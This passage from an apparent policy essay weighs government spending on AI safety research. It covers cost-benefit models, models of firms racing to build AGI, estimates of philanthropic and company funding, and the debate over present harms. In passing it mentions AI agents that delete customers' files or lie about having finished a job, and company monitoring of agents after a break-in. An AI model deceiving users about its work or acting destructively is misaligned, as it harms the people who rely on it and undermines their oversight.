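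The baseline result also fails a simple check. People would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk, but the recommended 15.8% a year for ten years totals 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. In dollars, each American would pay about $134,000 to cut their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error is a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of spending toward mitigation but measures the cost against a value of life expressed in single years of consumption, as if people went without the money for only one year. If the cost covers all ten years, "years" drops out of the condition, the baseline product becomes 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

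This correction means that the headline percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them, including the 8.1% mean, which comes from the same equation. It does not show that AI safety is a poor investment. The rule of thumb still holds, but with a smaller figure of 1.8%. That is a total of about $1,000 per person, or $100 a year over a decade, which for the United States is about $34 billion a year.

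Jones (2026) has since made a more modest claim in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calling it "easy to justify" spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion, on safety. Over ten years, that would cost $1 trillion. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would pay for itself by cutting every American's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. A trillion dollars could plausibly achieve that, but the model contains no evidence that it would.

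### A package costed by ordinary budget rules

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package of measures against the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI passes the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to safety rules, rather than looking for the best budget. The package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

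With fewer than 9 billion people alive, a catastrophe of that size would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying, so reducing the risk of one by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start of the decade and gets all the benefit at the end. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate in official use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

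These choices are cautious, and the calculation leaves out the lives of foreigners. With a value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

Their argument is weakest on how much the package would reduce the risk, which they assert without demonstrating. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in everything people are unsure about, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of catastrophe from the three sources at about 1.85% per decade, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the total risk.

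The package also provides little evidence about the value of AI spending in particular. Shulman and Thornley list costs of about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Nearly 94% is for pandemic measures, which they argue would be worth the money just for preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI portion achieved nothing, though that portion could also be the best value in it. An official who wants to fund AI research has to test it separately.

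### What a billion dollars has to achieve

The same figures give a break-even point for a programme of any size. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points (1,000 in a million) is worth $646 billion, then cutting it by one in a million is worth $646 million. A $1 billion programme therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of global catastrophe over the decade by about 1.5 in a million, which is equivalent to saving about 280 American lives.

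The disputed monetary value of a life affects this threshold only moderately. With the $11.8 million value and 3% discount rate, it falls from 1.5 in a million to about 0.6 in a million. The size of the risk matters more, because removing a given fraction of a large risk does more good than removing the same fraction of a small one. The table applies the threshold to the low, middle and high estimates of AI risk used earlier, again spread evenly over the years to 2100. The threshold and the estimates match only roughly, because some of the surveys behind the estimates also included futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

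| Estimate of AI risk by 2100 | Chance per decade | Fraction of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.4% | 0.05% | 1 in 350 |
| Middle: 4% | 0.55% | 1 in 3,600 |
| High: 15% | 2.2% | 1 in 14,000 |

Even a sensible programme may fall short of these thresholds, because most research projects in any field change nothing outside it. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 10% chance of producing a safety method that companies would not have found anyway, there is a 10% chance that developers then adopt it, and adoption would prevent 5% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. On average, the programme would remove 1 part in 2,000 of the risk, so it is worth funding on the middle and high estimates but not on the low one. If the chance of adoption is 2% instead, the fraction falls to 1 in 10,000, and the programme is worth funding only on the high estimate.

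All three numbers in that example are invented, and a real applicant's would be little more reliable. Some work may also do net harm if the capability advance it causes outweighs the safety gained. An official can ask applicants to explain each link separately: what the programme would discover, why nobody else would discover it, who would use the result, and which failures it would stop. A proposal that leaves any of these questions unanswered does not meet the threshold, however low it is.

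### The guess in the middle

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper at a conference in July 2025. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari praises the paper's boldness and transparency, but the slide has two question marks above the sign at the step where the effectiveness figure of 0.01 enters the calculation.

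Jones's paper justifies the effectiveness of 0.01 only as plausible, and its formula has question marks after both that figure and the 1% risk. An effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1% would also give 1.8%. The inputs are placeholders that show how the formula works, so the 1.8% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

Measured as the reduction in risk per $1 billion spent, the published assumptions differ by a factor of more than 100 and fall on both sides of the break-even point, which is 1.5 in a million. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion of American spending lowers the risk by about 0.1 in a million. Shulman and Thornley's minimum for their package works out at 2.5 in a million, and their preferred estimate at 12.5. Jones's figure is probably a little low, since early spending in a neglected field is likely to achieve more than a smooth curve fitted to whole years of GDP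 would suggest. The comparison also overstates the case for AI research, because the higher figures come from a package made up mostly of pandemic measures.

Lashkari also raises the possibility that officials should treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Someone averse to ambiguity, in the economists' sense, considers every probability that the evidence allows and chooses the action with the best result in the worst case. This may be a reason against a large budget, because the worst case could be one in which the risk is high and spending does nothing to reduce it, so the money is better saved. Caution about catastrophe supports spending only if officials have some confidence that the spending works.

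Lashkari also suggests funding research in stages, which is more useful advice for a budget official. The model allows only one choice, at the start, but governments can learn as they go. A government can start a small programme, measure whether developers adopt its results, and then expand or close it. Early research also shows how effective later research is likely to be, a benefit that neither calculation includes.

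### Pricing the death of everyone

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from people's choices about small, separate risks. Applying them to a catastrophe raises two different concerns, because the risk is large and because it falls on many people at once.

One objection is that values drawn from small risks may not apply to large ones. A worker who wants $1,000 more to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance, and someone without $10 million could not pay that much to avoid certain death. This is a reason not to multiply $10 million by the whole of a 1% risk. It hardly affects the break-even test, because a $1 billion programme that just passes the test lowers each American's chance of dying by less than one in a million, which is smaller than the risks in the wage studies.

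The other worry is whether human extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, which Lashkari also questions. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) looks for evidence in government spending on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By Chevalier's rough estimate, American work on deflecting them has cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of a strike that destroys the United States by 12 in a million over ten years. With 340 million people at risk, the government has in effect paid about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

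If $750,000 is the right price, a $1 billion AI programme would have to cut the risk by about 14 in a million instead of 1.5 in a million, and even Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate for their package would fall just short. But the asteroid budget is a poor guide to what people want. Chevalier notes that in a 2023 survey only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Using the budget to set the price would also be circular, because the dispute is about whether governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. The asteroid case is better evidence about politics, since a threat that everyone understands, with a technology that works, still attracted little money.

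There are also reasons to pay more than the ordinary price per life. Shulman and Thornley think preventing a death in a nuclear winter or an engineered plague is worth more because these are worse ways to die. They point out that, for the same reason, American and British officials have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than deaths in accidents. Lashkari mentions AI catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few hands. Preventing these would be worth a great deal too, but a price per life doesn't include them.

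*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which means they discount the future at a higher rate. Having children offers some protection against one's own death but none against everyone's, so a greater threat gives people less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing the threat. Jones holds the discount rate fixed at 1% a year. Adding the high estimate's yearly risk of about 0.2% to that rate lowers the value of 30 further years of life by about 3%, so the effect on the value of prevention is small for the risks considered here. But this impatience may help explain why worry about catastrophe has not led to much spending.

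### Mitigation is broader than research

In Jones's model, mitigation is anything that lowers the risk. Gilson's article describes it as money diverted from the AI race to safety research, but Jones's August slides list other possible forms, such as slowing down or concentrating on narrow uses like medical research. The Covid comparison fits these two options better than it fits research, because the 4% of GDP was mostly output that people went without, and only a small part paid for laboratories. If the analogy supports anything, it supports giving up some of the economic gains from AI at least as much as it supports research grants.

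Lashkari puts all investment in AI at about 1% of American GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would be about 16 times that investment. No research field could absorb that much money. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, which makes it hard to separate mitigation from slower development. The model does not support the claim that economists recommend spending 8% of GDP on AI safety research.

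*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers during an 18-month period of rapid progress. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later risk of losing control, so work done early reduces more of these risks. In the main calculation, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the freed computing power goes to safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less alarming starting assumption.

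On these figures, research would be exceptionally good value. Two months of one company's services would remove between a third and a half of the risk, whereas in Jones's baseline a year's output of the whole American economy removes a quarter. But Gan took the inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the result as a conditional scenario built on judgments about risk. The model is useful for deciding when to do safety research and whose computing power to use, but the productivity of that research is an assumption, as it is for Jones and for Shulman and Thornley.

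### Tiny probabilities and future people

People have long objected to the kind of expected-value reasoning used in the break-even example. If a loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it seems to justify any expense, and anyone with a frightening enough story can claim the whole budget.

The complaint has most force when the potential loss is unlimited, but here it is finite. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, preventing a catastrophe that was certain to happen at the end of the decade would be worth $646 trillion to Americans. Reducing the risk by one in a billion would therefore be worth $646,000, and a far-fetched scenario with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right would justify spending only $646. Even the low estimate of the actual risk is much higher, at about 1 in 1,850 per decade.

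The remaining complaint is about evidence. A road-safety scheme that saves 280 lives shows up in the accident statistics, and one that fails to save them can lose its funding. An AI programme that saves the same 280 lives on average will almost certainly save nobody, but has a tiny chance of saving billions. Nobody will be able to tell from statistics whether it cut the risk by 1.5 in a million, by 15 in a million or not at all, so advocates can always claim that it is above the threshold. The remedy is to judge programmes by observable intermediate results, such as whether a new test catches failures that older ones missed, and to be suspicious of any proposal that relies on the size of the disaster to make up for a vague account of how it would help.

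Counting future generations raises the stakes. Jones made a modest addition of one future generation, as numerous as the present one, and valued each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the stakes. In the baseline, the best share of GDP to spend on prevention rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero falls from 33% to 15%. These percentages have the same mismatch of units as the others, but the direction of the change is right. In the break-even test, tripling the stakes would lower the threshold from 1.5 to about 0.5 in a million. The larger stakes apply only to catastrophes that end humanity, since future generations could still follow a disaster that killed 5 billion people.

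Longtermists, who hold that ensuring a good long-term future is especially important, often go much further and count all the people who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley, although sympathetic to the movement, think governments cannot use this argument. Many citizens do not accept that failing to bring future people into existence is a loss to be counted this way. The complaint about tiny probabilities also applies most strongly here, because the argument would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on people now for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate.

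Governments can justify the package without counting its benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the life-years Americans would gain from preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were already alive in 2025. That portion is worth about $517 billion, which is more than the package costs. Where citizens also care about later generations, Shulman and Thornley propose measuring how much those citizens would pay to protect them and adding that amount to the benefits. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley would spend it on measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

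## Who pays for safety research now, and why it falls short

A government gains nothing by paying for safety research that companies or donors would have funded anyway, however much preventing an AI catastrophe is worth. The case for public funding therefore depends on showing why companies and donors spend too little on this research, and roughly how much they spend now. Economists have written a good deal about why private funding falls short, but the figures on current spending are poor.

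### Why a careful company might still underspend

If an AI system causes a disaster, the developer's shareholders lose at most what they invested, while many of the victims may never have dealt with the company. Lawsuits could make a developer account for the harm it causes, but only up to the value of what it owns, and no company could pay for more than a small fraction of the harm from a global catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for firms that cannot cover the harm they might cause. Such a firm has no financial reason to prevent the harm it could never pay for. Trout has an interest here, as an employee of an AI insurer who proposes an insurance mandate, but the point is standard in law and economics.

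Another problem is that rivals can copy research findings. Suppose a new safety method costs $60 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in accident costs. It is worth $100 million to the industry, but a developer that pays for it alone loses $40 million. The developer could keep the method secret or charge rivals for it, but then fewer systems would use it and outsiders would be less safe. Trout adds that safety research has large fixed costs, which a developer has to pay upfront.

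Companies still give findings away, as Anthropic did with its method for translating activations. They may publish to attract researchers, to impress regulators, or because their staff believe in the work. The copying problem is a reason to expect too little research, but a budget official can't use it to estimate the size of the shortfall.

Safety work also takes time, so a company that spends six months on extra tests may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that skips them. Most recent economic work on AI safety is about this problem.

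### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe but delays its arrival. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

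Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if the industry's total resources are fixed but split among more firms, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The intuition is that safety mostly protects the winner's prize. A firm with nine rivals will probably not win that prize, so it has less reason to spend money protecting it than a firm with only one rival.

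The paper also identifies a critical market size, apparently measured in firms, above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. An example much simpler than the paper's model shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of doom is 20%, and doom would cause each firm a loss of 50. With two equal firms, each has a 40% chance of enjoying the prize, worth 40, and an expected loss from doom of 10, so the race is worth 30 to each. With ten firms, the chance of enjoying the prize falls to 8% but the expected loss is still 10, so each firm has an expected net loss of 2. All ten would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that drops out gives up its 8 and still faces the loss of 10, because the other nine carry on. In this example the race stops being worthwhile at eight firms. If the chance of doom rose with the number of firms, as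 it does in the full model, that would happen with fewer firms.

In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where they work, Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda use this result to explain why some company heads warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the systems they warn about. The result may also explain why these company heads ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to cut safety to keep up, so a firm can want such a rule out of self-interest.

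The most important result for public funding is that giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but makes it less safe above the critical size. In both cases, AGI arrives sooner. A general subsidy to AI companies, such as cheap computing power or a tax credit for all research, could therefore increase the risk in a crowded market. To avoid this, public money has to be tied to safety work or go to somebody outside the race.

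The result about the number of firms is less secure than the rest. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make everyone *less* reckless. Because the two models give opposite results for the effect of an extra competitor, they are weak grounds for merging AI companies. The finding that firms may race at a loss looks more secure, because *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches it by a different method, treating the decision to invest in AGI like a financial option. The paper calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

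Some evidence from the industry fits these models. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Share filings tend to emphasize risks to the business, but insiders said much the same a month earlier, when they told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

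*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers a scenario in which three companies go through a dangerous period of rapid progress. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Gan attributes the added risk from racing partly to the contest for the prize and partly to each company ignoring the harm it does to the others. The contest accounts for about 65% of the added risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

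These percentages deserve little weight. The 18-month figure is again the AI Futures Project's assumption, and Gan sets the strength of the contest to produce it, so the effect of anything else that hurries companies, such as overconfidence or rivalry between states, is attributed to the contest. The companies' joint payoff also excludes the effects on anyone who does not own a stake in them.

In the same scenario, making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule on speed lowers it to 4%. The inputs are guesses, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that research money, which deals well with the copying problem, does much less about the race.

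### Releasing early, or waiting for someone else

A race can also affect when companies release a system they have already built. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms over two periods. Either firm's system may turn out to be unsafe. A firm can release in the first period, which shows everyone whether the system is safe, or it can test privately and release in the second period if the test finds nothing wrong. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when the other arrives. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays damages, which cover only part of the harm to society.

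A numerical example using their equations shows how the first-mover advantage works. Suppose a safe system earns a sole seller 1 unit per period, an unsafe one costs its owner 10 in damages, and the chance that a system is unsafe is 10%. Releasing it untested is then worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 in the first period. If tests are perfectly reliable, two firms acting together would wait. The table shows what they do when they compete, if both periods count equally and the correlation between the two systems' risks is 0.5.

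| Market share the first mover keeps | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| 55% | Both test first |
| 60% | Each releases untested if it expects the other to |
| 70% | Both release untested, whatever they expect |

The technology is equally dangerous in all three rows. In the middle row, the firms could settle on both testing or both releasing untested, and Choi and colleagues attribute the second outcome to fear of missing out. Each firm then earns less than if both had tested, and the public bears a risk that the tests would have removed.

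The opposite problem arises when tests are poor and the two firms' systems are so alike that releasing one would show whether the other is safe. Each firm may then wait for its rival to release first. Choi and colleagues count this as a loss to the firms, but where the potential harm is catastrophic and the two periods matter about equally, society would also be better off if both waited. Waiting for a rival is more harmful in research, because it can mean that nobody does the work.

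Public money for better tests would help in this model, but it would not be enough on its own. More reliable tests weaken each firm's reason to release early. They also increase the number of cases in which the two firms would be better off jointly if both waited, including some in which a firm deciding alone would still rush. Somebody therefore has to make sure that firms use the tests before they release.

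Choi and colleagues' model leaves out spending on safety research and assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When a release is irreversible, the case for experimenting on the public is much weaker than their equations imply.

### What customers, courts and reputation already buy

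Many people in the industry would object that these models leave out how much money there is in being safe. Businesses do not want an agent that deletes their files or lies about having finished a job. Anthropic has promoted the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer makes safety a selling point and forces others to match it. Even the post *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that customers complain about untrustworthy models, that companies hurry to fix them, and that one company's fix puts pressure on the rest.

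Trout's analysis supports a good part of the objection. When a product injures its buyers, or the harm is small enough for the company to pay for, market pressure and the threat of lawsuits give firms solid reasons to be careful. Market pressure works least well for catastrophes that harm people who are not customers, and founders who are optimistic about their own products tend to underestimate these risks. Concern for reputation also gives each company too little incentive to prevent a major accident, which Trout compares to Three Mile Island. Such an accident at one AI company would damage the whole industry, so each company gets only part of the benefit of preventing it.

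Companies can also move quickly once something has gone wrong. In August 2026, a month after disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training and said that new safety monitoring was adding about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is a large cost for a company to accept, but it came after the incident. A company that waits for an incident before acting will be too late if the incident is one it cannot survive.

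Companies will probably fund much of the field without public money. They will make models reliable and obedient, because customers pay for that. They will build filters against misuse, at least for harms that the press or a court could trace to them. After the incidents of 2026, they also have good reason to monitor their own agents.

AI companies have much less reason to study failures that will appear only in far more capable systems, because no current sale depends on the answer and rivals would share the benefit. They also have much less reason to study how agents from many companies might interact, which no single company can observe. Research that might show that a company's next product should not go on sale is the hardest for that company to fund. Some companies do all three kinds of research to some extent, but these are the areas where public money is least likely to pay for work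 that would have happened anyway.

### What each source spends

No developer publishes a full account of its spending on safety, though Anthropic has come closest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety.

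The 6% can't be converted into dollars by applying it to Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure, because it covers only the computing used for research and development, and some of the total serves customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that total at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Neither the 6% nor the total includes researchers' salaries, which matter a great deal because some of the best safety research needs little computing.

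Funders' grant lists and public statements allow a rough estimate of total philanthropic funding. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Other sources include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances.

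| Source | 2025 | 2026 | How reliable the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | No total | No total | One company's estimate for one week |
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | Perhaps $1 billion | 2025 omits unpublished grants; 2026 is a forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | 2026 doubles the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million | A guess, based on $130 million in early grants and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
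| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | About $100 million | 2026 is the funder's plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | About $30 million | 2026 is the middle of a planned range |
| Smaller funders | About $20 million | About $50 million | Partly guesses |
| **All philanthropy** | **About $550 million** | **About $1.8 billion** | Counts some money twice |
| Governments | No total | No total | Budgets mix research with testing and other work |

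The 2025 philanthropic total is fairly reliable, though it may be too low. The 2026 total consists mostly of expected giving. Both overstate spending on *research*, because the same funders also pay for policy work, training courses and campaigns to restrict AI. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Public spending is the hardest to add up, because a single institute may test models, advise ministers and award grants from one budget. Britain's additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute is a large sum for a government body in this field, but it is well below what Coefficient Giving alone may give out in 2026.

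Funding for safety research is small compared with AI investment. Lashkari estimates that AI investment is about 1% of American GDP, which implies roughly $310 billion a year. Philanthropic funding for safety research in 2025 was about 0.2% of that. The total expected for 2026 would be 0.6% of the same sum, but investment has grown since that estimate.

Estimates of safety's share of AI spending differ enormously because they count different things. Anthropic's 6% is about thirty times the 0.2% for philanthropy, but the total used for Anthropic's figure leaves out the cost of serving customers, while the total used for philanthropy includes data centres built mainly to serve them. The share also depends on what counts as safety spending. If OpenAI includes its new monitoring, its share jumps even if it runs no new experiments, because watching agents at work is an operating cost rather than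 research.

The most informative ratio would compare safety research with capability research across the whole industry, counting staff as well as chips, but nobody has published one. Anthropic's figure is the nearest substitute. Leading researchers asked for a one-third share in 2023, and Anthropic's figure is less than a fifth of that.

### The objection that the field already has enough money

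If these forecasts are right, philanthropic funding more than tripled in a year. A sceptical budget official could reasonably say that AI safety is no longer neglected. The first few hundred million dollars presumably went to the most promising people and ideas, so the next billion will fund weaker projects or raise the salaries of existing researchers. If others have already funded the best work, the break-even test from the previous section is no easier to pass.

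This objection is serious, and advocates who still quote spending figures from a few years ago can't answer it. Part of the answer is that the problem has grown too. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year, by You's estimate, which is faster than philanthropy grew even in this exceptional year. But a better reason for public funding is that it can buy things private money can't. Keeping pace with AI investment is not a goal in itself and would be a poor reason to spend tax money.

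The first problem is researchers' lack of independence from their funders. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the expected philanthropic total, so the field could shrink drastically if two donors changed their minds. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, one of the companies whose products most need scrutiny. A researcher whose findings annoyed the main donor or OpenAI would have few other sources of funding, even if the grants themselves are good.

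Researchers inside companies are even more exposed, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter denying misconduct, and OpenAI replied the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

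OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the reason given was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, and they fear that former colleagues will now be less willing to disagree openly.

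OpenAI did not say what the sensitive information was, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The company may well have had real secrets to protect, since a report on a break-in can reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. It had also invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report in late August, which suggests OpenAI was not trying to hide everything. The concern about independence remains whoever is right, because OpenAI chose the outside investigator, defined what counted as sensitive, and decided whether the employees who dealt with that investigator kept their jobs. Research under these conditions can be excellent, but a government that needs to know whether a system is dangerous should still want some researchers who are not paid by its developer.

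Public funding would not have saved the three researchers' jobs, and it doesn't by itself solve the problem of access. Outside researchers can study only what companies let them see. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would be a big improvement, but a company that offers access can withdraw it, and no grant, public or private, can prevent that. Governments have an advantage here only because they can combine funding with legal powers and let cleared staff work with classified information about weapons.

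The other advantage of public funding is legitimacy. Eventually a regulator may want to block a release, or a court may have to decide whether a developer was careless. However good the science is, evidence paid for by the developer will look too lenient, and evidence paid for by a donor who campaigns for restrictions will look hostile. A public body answers to a legislature and can publish its methods under general rules that were not written for the case at hand. But it has biases too, since a government that is counting on AI for growth, or wants its own companies to win, may be no more willing to hear bad news than the companies are.

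These advantages apply to some kinds of spending far more than others. The objection is right about small grants to individuals and new projects. Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects directly, made 234 grants in 2025, totalling about $6 million, and can pay out within days. A ministry would be slower and would mostly fund people who could have got the money elsewhere. The objection is also reasonable for training courses and for ordinary technical projects at universities that several foundations already support, because private donors might respond to a new public programme by moving their money to something else. It is weakest for long-running laboratories that need a dependable budget, tests that developers would rather not commission, and work that requires secret information.

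## Other claims on public money and attention

AI safety research may be worth its cost, and may include work that only governments would fund, without deserving to come first. Many critics accept that AI carries some risk of catastrophe but think governments have more urgent problems, or distrust the people asking for action.

### Harms that AI already causes

In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction is a distraction. They point to wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Employers, they write, use management software that cheats workers of pay, or lay people off and rehire them for less to correct an AI system's output.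 They say that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, Bender and two colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2023 about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they trace the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and therefore want rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

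Present harms have an advantage in competing for public money because the victims already exist and officials often know the remedy. A labour inspector, for example, can recover unpaid wages this year. One can favour spending on present harms without thinking that the risk of catastrophe is zero. A House of Lords committee could not rule out catastrophe but thought it less likely than cyberattacks, terrorist content or disinformation, and did not want it to distract policymakers from those risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

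The word "distraction" adds the causal claim that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this claim into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies and politicians towards future systems. These effects supposedly draw attention away from present harms.

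Swoboda and colleagues find the first steps poorly supported. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. Their argument shows that critics have not proved the causal claim, which could still be true.

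### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

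Participants in three of the groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated outcomes of each kind. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

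The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms.

In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. There is therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people forget about discrimination or job losses.

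This evidence is much less informative about legislatures. Participants could give every harm a high rating, but a committee that spends a day on rogue AI cannot spend the same day on wage theft. The effect of a few minutes of reading is also a poor guide to the effect of several years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

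At least one official decision fits the critics' account. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. However, the new remit included crime and cyberattacks, which are also present harms, and there is no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the change. A survey of newspaper readers could not detect this kind of decision, so researchers could test the objection better by tracking staff, hearings and budgets for enforcing discrimination law as spending on AI safety grows.

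### What the next million dollars would buy

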